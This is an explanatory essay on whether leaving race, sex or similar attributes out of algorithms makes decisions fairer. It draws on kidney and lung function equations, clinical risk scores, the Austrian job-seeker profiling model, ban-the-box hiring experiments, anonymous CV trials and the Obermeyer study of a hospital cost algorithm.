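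More diagnoses can bring earlier care, but an estimate of kidney function that is too low can also lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose or rule out a useful drug. Pharmacists were slower to switch to race-free estimates, and in June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations called for their use in decisions about medication too.

### Who gained transplants

The race adjustment matters most for patients who need a new kidney. They can start accumulating waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. With the adjustment, a blood test result that gave a white patient an estimate of 18 gave a Black patient about 21, which is too high to qualify. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they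 would have reached this threshold sooner without the adjustment.

In January 2023 the national transplant network began correcting Black candidates' waiting times for kidneys. According to SRTR, the US transplant registry, a programme must show that a Black candidate's estimated kidney function was above 20 with race included and would have been 20 or lower without it. The network then backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, and links the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. ConsultantLive reported no significant change for other candidates. The initial rise in Black candidates' transplant rate later partly reversed, according to HealthDay (2026).

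Gaps in old laboratory records limited who benefited. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) identified 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one, and 104 lacked the required test results.

Correcting waiting times is probably the clearest benefit to Black patients from the campaign against race adjustment, but it doesn't show that ignoring race is enough. The network had to know candidates' race to make the corrections. A race-blind rule introduced in 2023 would have helped future patients but would not have restored the waiting time that patients already on the list had lost.

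Accuracy and equal access can also favour different equations. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, largely solves the accuracy problem. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) found that equations using both markers had the same average bias for Black and non-Black participants, 1.8 units, though the figure for Black participants was imprecise. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (Lamb, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) found that the race-free equation with both markers came within 30% of measured function for 94.9% of patients, compared with 88.0% for the race-free equation with creatinine alone. Only 60 of the 1,167 participants were Black. A cystatin C test also costs more, at about £3.80 compared with £0.43 for creatinine.

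UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing 'Race Adjustment' May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) reports that the less accurate creatinine equation may do more to reduce racial differences in waiting time before dialysis. Its error favours Black patients in the transplant queue. A hospital's choice of blood test could therefore depend on whether it wants the most accurate estimate of kidney function or the smallest racial gap in waiting time.

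### A better rating for the same care

Removing race can also mislead the patients it appears to favour. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and people with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres on patient deaths, adjusted for how ill and disadvantaged the patients are. In July 2025 it stopped collecting race and ethnicity on the form patients complete when they start treatment.

Researchers recalculated old Medicare ratings for 6,895 dialysis centres without race, because it isn't yet clear how Medicare will calculate future ones. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026), 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, and about 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one, although the care was the same in both calculations.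 Presumably the calculation that included race predicted fewer deaths among Black dialysis patients, so removing race raised the expected number of deaths and made the actual number look better.

The gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients nearly disappeared. By that measure, the change succeeded, but patients choosing a centre need to know how well it keeps people like them alive. The change in ratings alone can't show whether the old adjustment was accurate. If it was, the new ratings could send Black patients to worse centres. If it was wrong, the new ratings correct an injustice to the centres that treat them.

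### When the formula defines what is normal

In a lung function test, a patient blows into a spirometer, and software compares the volume of air with a predicted value for someone of the same age, sex and height. Race-based equations predicted smaller volumes for Black patients, so the same breath looked closer to normal. The National Academies' *Examining the History, Consequences, and Effects of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms on Health Equity* (2023) describes a workshop where the emergency physician Jennifer Tsai cited data in which 81% of Black workers qualified for disability compensation with the race adjustment and 94% without it.

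The same new equation that can help a worker claim compensation can also make a surgeon more hesitant to operate. Surgeons use lung function to judge whether someone with lung cancer can safely lose part of a lung, so a lower reading could keep a Black patient from having an operation that might cure them. Zink and colleagues cite research on such patients as one reason for caution about removing race.

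Hospitals have moved away from race adjustment gradually. CERCA, a New York City coalition against race adjustment, says it helped persuade the American Thoracic Society to update its recommendations on lung function. According to the Digital Medicine Society, five of the eight institutions in the programme that chose to work on lung function were still planning the change in 2024. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reported that Philadelphia-area health systems had stopped using race adjustments. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reported that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools by November 2026.

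Accuracy is harder to judge for lung equations than for kidney equations. Researchers can compare a kidney estimate with measured filtration, but they can't measure how large someone's lungs ought to be. The predicted value is an average for people considered healthy. If polluted air has reduced lung capacity across a group, an equation based on that group's average will classify the reduced capacity as normal and still fit the group's data. A better test would be whether the equation's results predict breathlessness, illness or death.

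The US National Football League used a similar adjustment when compensating former players for brain injuries. Because the league compensated players for the difference between their current test scores and an assumed starting point, the adjustment effectively decided the claim. The league assumed that Black players had started with lower cognitive function, so a Black player with the same scores as a white player appeared to have lost less and was less likely to qualify.

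### Judging a formula by its consequences

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, argue that a medical algorithm's fairness depends on its effect on people, whatever its inputs. Doctors set a screening threshold at the level of risk above which the expected benefit of a test outweighs its drawbacks, such as expense, anxiety and unnecessary biopsies. The paper reasons that if the risk estimates are accurate, a single threshold gives each patient the decision that is best for them. A blind model that misjudges risk will put some people on the wrong side of that threshold.

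The same reasoning counts against forcing equal screening rates. In data from a US trial, a lung cancer model that includes race put 74% of Black participants and 62% of white participants above a 2% screening threshold, compared with about 35% of Asian and Hispanic participants. To screen every group at the white rate, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.6% for Black participants and lower it for Asian and Hispanic participants. Some Black people who would benefit from a scan would then miss it, while many lower-risk Asian and Hispanic people would have scans likely to do them more harm than good.

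However, the paper's own example suggests that leaving out race can be a small mistake. It compares two models trained to predict diabetes from age and body-mass index in about 18,000 people, one of which also uses race and ethnicity. The model without race clearly underestimated Asian people's risk, so it missed some who needed a blood test, and it overestimated white people's risk. Yet 94% of people got the same recommendation from both models. Most of the others were close to the threshold for recommending a test, where having the test or skipping it makes little difference. Including race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%, assuming, for simplicity, that every test costs the same and every detected case brings the same benefit.

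In the colorectal cancer study, the Black share of the top half rose by 8 percentage points, but Zink and colleagues didn't estimate how much health those patients would gain from screening. Moving many patients across an arbitrary cutoff may improve their health only slightly.

The argument is weaker when a treatment is scarce. There are far fewer donor kidneys than patients who need them, so moving one person up the queue moves someone else down. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers might want to give Black patients a larger share of transplants, but object to doing so through an equation that understates Black patients' kidney function, because doctors also use its estimates for diagnosis and treatment. Policymakers could pursue the same aim through a separate rule for the queue without distorting those other decisions.

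The effect of removing race from heart disease risk equations is hard to isolate. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) describes the new race-free PREVENT equations, which became the standard in March 2026. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to them would make about 17 million US adults ineligible for statins or blood-pressure drugs, including a disproportionate share of Black adults. But the older equations, which used race, overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group. Many of the people losing eligibility may never have needed the drugs, so the total is a poor measure of the effect of removing race.

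### What race is standing in for

Critics of race adjustment first ask why race predicts anything. At the National Academies workshop, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts argued that race is a political category and that inequality produces its biological consequences. Darshali Vyas, a physician who co-wrote a 2020 article cataloguing race adjustments across medicine, said that a statistical difference alone doesn't justify an adjustment and that developers also need to work out what race represents in that setting.

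Vyas's example was a calculator that predicted whether a woman who had previously had a caesarean could give birth vaginally. It gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success, so a doctor who saw a low score might have discouraged a woman from trying. Marital status and insurance type also predicted success, but the developers left them out and kept race. In 2021 they produced a version without race that was about as accurate overall, which supports Vyas's view that the calculator didn't need race. However, they didn't report its accuracy for each racial group, so it's unclear whether the new version misjudges some groups.

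*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends considering social and environmental causes directly. PREVENT does something similar by including a measure of how deprived the patient's postcode is, and its developers say it is well calibrated for Black patients. But this approach isn't always enough. When Zink and colleagues added education, income and health insurance to their analysis, family history still predicted cancer much better in white participants. Race may be a crude substitute for these social causes, but a hospital that removes it before finding a better one will still have worse predictions.

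A stronger objection is that a model given the sensitive attribute can learn a pattern that holds only in its training data. One US heart-failure score gives Black patients a lower risk of dying in hospital because fewer of them died in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Patients who had already seen a heart specialist were more likely to be admitted to specialist care, and Black patients had less access to those specialists. Black patients who were admitted may therefore have been unusually well cared for. At a hospital serving poorer patients, the score could understate Black patients' risk and direct intensive care away from them. Adding race could then make predictions worse for Black patients, even if it improved predictions in the original data.

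Race is also hard to record consistently. Tsai told the workshop that physicians misclassify the race of more than half their patients. Zink and colleagues used self-reported race, so a clinic that relies on staff guesses shouldn't expect the same improvement. For someone with one Black and one white parent, the choice of category could decide whether they qualified for the transplant list under the old kidney equation.

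However, deleting race doesn't necessarily undo an earlier adjustment. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) examine four ways race correction can enter a medical AI system: explicit use of race, proxies, separate models for each race, and inputs already adjusted for race. They find that the intuitive fix fails to eliminate the bias in each case, often because past practice has shaped the data. For example, if a hospital trained a race-blind model on kidney estimates from before 2021, those estimates would still contain the 16% increase for Black patients. The hospital could recalculate them if it had kept the original creatinine results. Otherwise, it would need to know which patients' estimates its laboratory had raised.

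## When does leaving the attribute out make decisions fairer?

A blind model can narrow the gap between two groups when an aware model would give lower scores to the group that already gets fewer favourable decisions. If many of that group's members are close to the cutoff, the blind model approves more of them. Either decision is about as likely to be right in these close cases, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Höltgen and Oliver support this argument with proofs and tests on real data, in the strongest recent defence of blindness.

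They dispute the assumption that a model with more information about people must be more accurate and objective. They don't claim that deleting an attribute guarantees fairness, since proxies for it can remain.

### Equally accurate models that decide differently

*Model multiplicity* means that many models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still make different decisions about individual people. Suppose a college admits everyone with at least a 50% chance of graduating, and 10% of its applicants have a 52% chance. Admitting these applicants is right 52% of the time and rejecting them 48%, so a model that rejects them all is 0.4 percentage points less accurate overall (4% of 10%). If they are all women, and women are half of the applicants, rejecting them lowers women's admission rate by 20 percentage points.

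Höltgen and Oliver prove a general version of this. For a given loss of accuracy, the way to change the most decisions is to start by reversing those where the probability is closest to 50%. Equally accurate models can therefore disagree on many decisions when many people are near the cutoff, but on very few when most outcomes are nearly certain.

Calibration doesn't determine who should be approved either. Höltgen and Oliver imagine four equally common types of people, whose chances of success are 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%. A model that can distinguish all four types approves the last two. A model that can't distinguish the first three gives each of them their average, 45%, and approves only the fourth. A model that can't distinguish any of them gives everybody 51% and approves them all. All three models are calibrated, although the coarser ones are less accurate, and they approve half, a quarter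 and all of the population respectively.

Under US disparate-impact law, a company can't justify a practice that burdens one group if a less discriminatory alternative would serve its purpose equally well. Training a second model without the sensitive attribute is an easy way to look for one.

### How a small difference becomes a large gap

A yes-or-no cutoff can greatly enlarge a small difference. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and every man has a 52% chance of success and every woman 48%. An aware model with perfectly accurate probabilities and a 50% cutoff will accept every man and no women, so a 4-point difference in success rates becomes a 100-point gap in selection rates. A blind model gives everyone 50% and treats them all alike, but its accuracy is 50% instead of 52%.

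Logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can make this worse. It adds up the weighted inputs on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts the total back to a probability. A term for sex moves everyone by the same amount on that scale, but by different numbers of percentage points.

In Höltgen and Oliver's example, the term is 0.75, roughly the difference in log-odds between a 90% and a 95% chance. The table shows its effect in other cases, assuming men have the higher recorded success rate.

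| Woman's predicted chance | Prediction for a man with the same other inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| 32% | 50% | 18 points |
| 10% | 19% | 9 points |

With a 50% cutoff, the model rejects every woman whose predicted chance is between 32% and 50%, although it would accept a man with otherwise identical inputs.

Those predictions could still be correct if men and women differ by 0.75 at every level. But the difference may be smaller near the cutoff than elsewhere, and a model with a single term for sex can't represent that. Höltgen and Oliver found this problem in New York census data when they used only education and sex to predict who earned at least $50,000. The aware model classed men as high earners if they had at least an associate's degree, usually a two-year qualification, but women only if they had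 at least a master's. Around the cutoff, it overestimated men's chances of earning that much and underestimated women's.

They also tried boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees and can adjust for sex differently at each level of education.

| Model | Men classed as high earners | Women classed as high earners | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
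| Logistic regression, blind | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |
| Boosted trees, aware | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |

Switching to the more flexible method reduced the gap between men and women from 26.5 to 17.7 points, which suggests that the rigid term for sex caused about a third of the original gap. The rest comes from applying a cutoff to differences that are actually in the data.

Removing sex from the logistic regression reversed the gap, to 6 points in women's favour, because more of the women had advanced degrees. The new gap is smaller, but it doesn't obviously reflect who earns what more accurately. At the cutoff, the predictions made without sex were about right for men and slightly too high for women.

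### Tests on census and job-seeker records

Höltgen and Oliver then ran larger tests with full sets of inputs. They used US census records to predict income and employment, with 1.4 to 3.2 million people in each test, and 69,372 records of Swiss job seekers to predict who would find lasting work. They trained aware and blind versions of logistic regression and boosted trees. The blind versions left out sex or race in the census tests and gender or citizenship in the Swiss ones.

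The models that left the attribute out were never more than 1% less accurate, and they were sometimes more accurate. Their selection gaps were about 15% to 80% smaller. Removing race shrank the gap by around 20%, while removing sex produced the largest reductions. The choice of method affected accuracy far more than leaving the attribute out did. On the income data, boosted trees were right 82.1% of the time and logistic regression 77.4%.

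The gaps shrank even though the blind models still had inputs such as occupation and working hours, which are probably proxies for sex. Unless those proxies predict sex perfectly, they separate men and women less sharply than the sex column does, so a blind model gives the two groups closer scores.

The percentages can make the improvement look bigger than it is, because an 80% reduction in a small gap may be only a few points. Accuracy is also a crude measure of the harm from leaving the attribute out, since it counts both kinds of mistake equally. A college might mind rejecting a good student much more than admitting a weak one. Still, the small losses in accuracy are consistent with the diabetes comparison by Coots and colleagues, where including race added little benefit.

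### The Austrian employment algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm to sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes two forecasts. The first estimated a person's chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months, and anyone above 66% went into a high-chance group. The second estimated their chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years, and anyone below 25% went into a low-chance group. Everyone else went into a middle group, which was supposed to get most of the expensive support, such as training.

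The developers published one equation, a logistic regression for the short-term employment forecast. It gave a 52% chance to a young Austrian man with basic schooling and no children or other dependants to care for. Being a woman subtracted 0.14 on the log-odds scale, lowering the chance to 49%. Having care duties subtracted another 0.15, lowering it to 45%, but the model applied this penalty only to women. The AMS said that care duties had affected only women's employment in its data.

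Critics accused the AMS of building discrimination into the system. Officials replied that it followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible", a defence that Höltgen and Oliver take from *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020). The multiplicity argument is a good answer. Even if the probabilities are calibrated, another model might be equally accurate, and the choice of inputs and cutoffs still affects who gets support.

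Höltgen and Oliver couldn't get the Austrian data, so they tested this on the Swiss job seekers. They predicted each person's chance of working at least six of the next 24 months and put everyone below 25% in the low-chance group, which in their account would have had no access to job training.

| Model | Men in low-chance group | Women in low-chance group | Gap in points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
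| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, removing gender would have kept 22 more women in every 1,000 eligible for training and excluded 6 more men in every 1,000. AUC fell by about as much as it varied between random splits of the data. Removing gender had a much smaller effect with logistic regression, the method used in the published Austrian equation. But that equation was a simplified version of a procedure that sorted people by combinations of characteristics, so boosted trees may be the better guide.

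AUC is a weak test of this decision, though, because it depends on how a model ranks everyone, while the policy excludes only the few people at the bottom. It would be more useful to know how many of the people each model excluded went on to find work.

The Austrian system never went into full use. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS planned to introduce it nationwide in early 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a court ruled for the AMS in September 2025 because AMS advisers could overrule the algorithm. By then the AMS had deleted the data and nearly all of the work, which had cost about €2.5 million, and doesn't plan to restart the project.

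### When a smaller gap means less help

Removing an attribute helps a group if the model was using it in a way that made members less likely to receive a benefit. If the attribute was making them more likely to receive it, removing it hurts them. In the colorectal cancer study, for example, fewer Black patients would have qualified for screening if race had been left out.

The Austrian system had examples of both. Höltgen and Oliver connect its −0.14 penalty for women to the fact that 5% of women and 3% of men were in the low-chance group. But the equation with that penalty determined only who was in the high-chance group, which would have received the least support. It put 39% of men and 21% of women there, leaving 74% of women and 58% of men in the middle group, which the AMS wanted to train. The penalty critics objected to therefore made women more likely to get support, and removing it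 would probably have moved some of them out of the middle group.

The figures of 5% and 3% describe people with complete work records who had just become unemployed, and very few of them were in the low-chance group. AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal-treatment ombudsman, explains that the model raised women's estimated chances once they had been unemployed for a long time, and that women overall were therefore underrepresented in the low-chance group. Removing gender could have put more long-term unemployed women into it.

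| Austrian forecast | What the gender term did for women | Likely result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who had just become unemployed, short-term | Kept some out of the high-chance group | Fewer women get support |
| Long-term unemployed people | Kept some out of the low-chance group | Fewer women are in the middle group |
| People under 25, short-term | Put more in the high-chance group | More women get support |

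Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, studied the version for young people, using records of 678 job seekers in Vienna. In this version, being a woman raised the predicted chance of finding work. In the test data, women found work at a rate 9 percentage points higher than men, but the model classed them as high-chance at a rate 19 points higher. The reported figures imply that it put about 21% of women and under 2% of men in this group, which gets no support. Among people who didn't find work, the model was also more likely to class women as not needing help.

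These numbers are rough. The test set had only about 200 people, and the paper describes its coefficients as base-10 logarithms of odds ratios, whereas logistic regression normally uses natural logarithms. But a logistic regression the researchers trained themselves had a larger gap, of 30 points. This supports Höltgen and Oliver's claim that aware models can exaggerate differences in the data. Here the exaggeration hurt the group with the *higher* recorded success rate.

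It is also unclear whether being in the low-chance group would have been bad for an Austrian job seeker. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* says the AMS would give people in this group less help and might send them to other institutions. The AMS's letter says they could choose between its own advisers and outside centres offering at least twice as much individual attention. If the outside centres were good, keeping more women in the middle group might not have helped them.

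Other countries use the same kind of forecast differently. As Zezulka and Genin (2024) describe in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, the employment service in Flanders uses risk scores to decide whom to contact first, giving priority to people at higher risk of long-term unemployment. Suppose a service like that used the Swiss boosted-tree model and contacted everyone below the 25% cutoff first. Removing gender would narrow the gap in predictions, but women would get less help, because the number of women contacted early would fall from 83 to 61 in every 1,000.

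The rule for allocating support can also matter more than the inputs. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) simulates an employment service that offers training to unemployed people. An Austrian-style rule, which favoured people with middling chances of finding work, widened the gender gap in re-employment to 17 percentage points, while a Flemish-style rule narrowed it. Neither had much effect on the overall re-employment rate. This is a simple model, but there is also evidence about the real Austrian plan. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence for the plan's main assumption, that employment programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium ones. If the programmes work as well for the low-prospect group, the AMS had little reason to exclude it, and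 removing gender would have corrected only a small part of the problem.

### Is a smaller selection gap fairer?

Höltgen and Oliver measure fairness mainly by the gap between groups' selection rates, and assume that a smaller gap is often better if accuracy doesn't fall much. That is reasonable for a place on a training programme, which will usually do little harm to someone who doesn't need it. It is less convincing for a loan, because a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused. The case for narrowing the gap is also stronger when a group's recorded success rate is lower because of past discrimination. If employers rejected qualified women, a model that gives women lower scores because they are women repeats those employers' decisions. A model that isn't told applicants' sex still learns from the same records, but it can reproduce less of the difference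 between men and women.

Even when a smaller gap is the right aim, removing the attribute may not be the best way to get it. Höltgen and Oliver chose not to compare blindness with methods designed to reduce gaps. Achterhold and colleagues tested several of these methods, but didn't test simply removing gender. One method adjusted the Austrian model's decisions separately for men and women to make the error rates similar. It cut the gap from 19 points to 2 and lowered accuracy from 67% to 64%. But it requires each person's gender at the time of the decision, so a blind system couldn't use it.

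Höltgen and Oliver recommend testing models both with and without the protected attribute where possible, and asking for a clear justification before using it. They also warn against removing attributes by default, particularly in medicine. An organisation can compare the two models only if it has recorded the attribute, and it can tell whether a smaller gap in the results is an improvement only if it knows what each classification leads to.

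## What happened when institutions removed the information?

Testing a blind model against an aware one on the same records doesn't show how people respond when information is removed. An employer who can no longer see a fact may start guessing it. Much of the evidence comes from hiring, where researchers can send out applications that differ only in what they reveal.

### Hiding criminal records

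Many US job application forms have a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws make employers remove it, but employers can still check an applicant's record later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hoped the laws would reduce unemployment among Black men in particular, because by one estimate 25% of the US Black population has a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else.

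Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictional young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City. They sent some before and some after each place's ban-the-box law took effect in 2015. The jobs were entry-level, mostly in chain shops and restaurants. The applications went out in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and the researchers randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction. They then counted callbacks, which are attempts by the employer to contact the applicant.

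*Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the randomised-trial research centre J-PAL, gives the rates at companies that removed the box.

| | Black applicants called back | White applicants called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

After ban-the-box laws made employers remove the question about convictions from their application forms, white applicants' advantage at those employers rose from 7% more callbacks to 43% more. A general change in hiring could have caused this. To check, an earlier version of the study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), used a comparison group of employers that had never asked about convictions, whose forms the laws didn't change. The change in the racial gap was still about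 4 percentage points greater at employers that removed the question, and this difference was fairly similar in New Jersey and New York City.

The average callback rate for Black applicants hardly changed because those with convictions got slightly more callbacks and those without got substantially fewer. White applicants with convictions gained much more than Black applicants with convictions, and white applicants without convictions had no comparable loss. The average effect on Black applicants would probably be worse in a real applicant pool, since about half the fictional Black applicants had a conviction and most real ones don't.

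The usual explanation is *statistical discrimination*, which means judging someone by the average for their group, or by what one believes the average to be, because the fact about the individual is missing. The size of the effect suggests that employers' beliefs were wrong. Employers that asked about convictions called back 13.4% of applicants without one and 8.2% of applicants with one. Suppose that after the law they treated each group according to its true conviction rate:

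Black applicants: 0.75 × 13.4% + 0.25 × 8.2% = 12.1%

Other applicants: 0.94 × 13.4% + 0.06 × 8.2% = 13.1%

That would add 1 point to the racial gap, but the gap grew by 3.6 points. To produce that increase, the two groups' conviction rates would have to differ by nearly 70 percentage points instead of 19. The calculation is crude because the conviction rates describe whole populations, not young men applying for shop work. Employers who contact only their top few candidates could also turn a small difference in estimated risk into a large difference in callbacks. But Agan and Starr also conclude that employers relied on exaggerated ideas of how often Black applicants have convictions.

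Some of the fictional applicants had a GED (a high school equivalency certificate) instead of a diploma. According to J-PAL, a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks. Employers apparently ignored the GED and used race, whereas a model trained on accurate records would have given weight to the GED.

Hiding other facts seems to have similar effects. EconoFact reports that banning employers from checking credit histories reduced Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 7–16%, and that allowing drug tests raised employment among low-skilled Black men by 7–30%.

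The evidence is less clear on whether ban-the-box laws reduced employment among Black men. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) used differences in when places adopted the laws and found that employment among young, low-skilled Black men fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. But *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) found that the earlier study had miscoded some of the laws. With those errors corrected, one national survey still showed a similar fall. A second, much larger survey showed no significant effect, although its size should have made such a fall easier to detect.

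The effect of ban-the-box laws on one group of Black workers doesn't show how they affected others. Deborah Kreuze, summarising an early version of Doleac and Hansen's study, reported that employment rose among older, low-skilled Black men and highly educated Black women. The economists Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger concluded that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women, according to the Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*. Women are less likely than men to have convictions, so they lose an advantage when employers can't see who has one.

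Agan and Starr discuss earlier research on online criminal-record databases, which found that young Black men without records did better when employers could check records. Young Black men as a whole seem to have done worse, however, because those with records lost more than those without gained. The callback experiment is therefore strong evidence that employers used race as a substitute when criminal records were hidden, but much weaker evidence about whether the laws did more harm than good.

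### Taking the name off a CV

If employers who can't see convictions rely on race instead, one possible remedy, which J-PAL mentions, is to hide race too. Trials of anonymous CVs outside the US have had mixed results.

Around 2010, the French public employment service offered to anonymise the CVs it sent to hiring firms. Among the firms that agreed, the researchers Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon randomly chose which ones would get anonymous CVs. With names on the CVs, about one in ten candidates who had an immigrant background or lived in a deprived area got an interview, compared with one in eight other candidates. With anonymous CVs, the figures were one in 22 and one in six.

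The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a recruiter may hold an employment gap less against a candidate who has probably faced discrimination, but can't make that allowance without knowing who the candidate is. A blind model has the same problem when it gives one weight to experience that means different things for different groups. The second is that the firms had volunteered for the trial and were already unusually willing to interview minority candidates. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what anonymity would do at a firm that throws away CVs with foreign names.

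An Australian trial had a similar result. In 2017 the government's behavioural economics team asked more than 2,100 public servants to shortlist hypothetical candidates for a senior job, with or without identifying details. When they could see those details, they were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men. They also favoured candidates from ethnic minorities, so removing names would have reduced diversity. People may choose more carefully in an exercise than at work, though, particularly if they guess its purpose.

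Anonymity did help in Gothenburg, Sweden, where parts of the city administration hid applicants' names and sex in the mid-2000s. The economists Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans found that women and people of non-Western origin became more likely to get an interview. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin didn't, perhaps because employers discriminated at the interview instead. The city didn't choose the participating districts at random, so this evidence is weaker than the French trial's.

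These results are compatible because hiding names helps a group only if recruiters were penalizing its members for them, just as removing an attribute from a model helps a group only if the model was penalizing its members for that attribute. To predict the effect of hiding names, an employer would need to know whether its recruiters were doing this.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

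An algorithm has no stereotypes unless its data or designers supply them. A blind algorithm may still produce unequal results because an input serves as a proxy for the missing attribute, as people often assume, or because the recorded outcome was biased. Either problem can go unnoticed if the organisation never compares results between groups. The two problems need different remedies, since removing a proxy can stop a model from recovering race, for example, but the model will still be wrong about a group if it is predicting the wrong outcome.

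The algorithm that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care is the best-documented case of a biased label. Researchers often call healthcare cost a "proxy" for health, meaning that it stood in for the outcome, not for race.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the algorithm's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The inputs included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

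The algorithm nevertheless predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including mistrust of the health system, discrimination by doctors and practical barriers such as transport.

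Judging by these figures, withholding race probably wasn't the cause. If the algorithm had received race, it would have corrected its cost predictions to match each group's actual costs. That would have raised Black patients' predicted costs by about 3% at the median score and 4% in the top 5%, far too little to offset a 26% difference in chronic conditions.

Changing the label had a much larger effect. The researchers trained new models without race, some to predict cost and one to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under the one that predicted illness. The illness model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would have a reason to prefer the original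 label. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the doctors' choices with several simulated rules for enrolling the same number of patients.

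| How the hospital chooses patients | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

Doctors had access to patients' records, but their choices were barely different from random selection among people with similar scores, so their review did little to make up for the wrong label.

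### When other inputs carry the attribute

Facebook's advertising system is a cleaner example of proxies, because the company ran versions with and without sensitive attributes side by side. An advertiser could upload a list of customers, and Facebook would find other users who resembled them. In 2019, to settle lawsuits by civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to offer a separate version for housing, job and credit adverts that didn't use attributes such as age, sex or postcode. It called the audiences this version produced "Special Ad Audiences".

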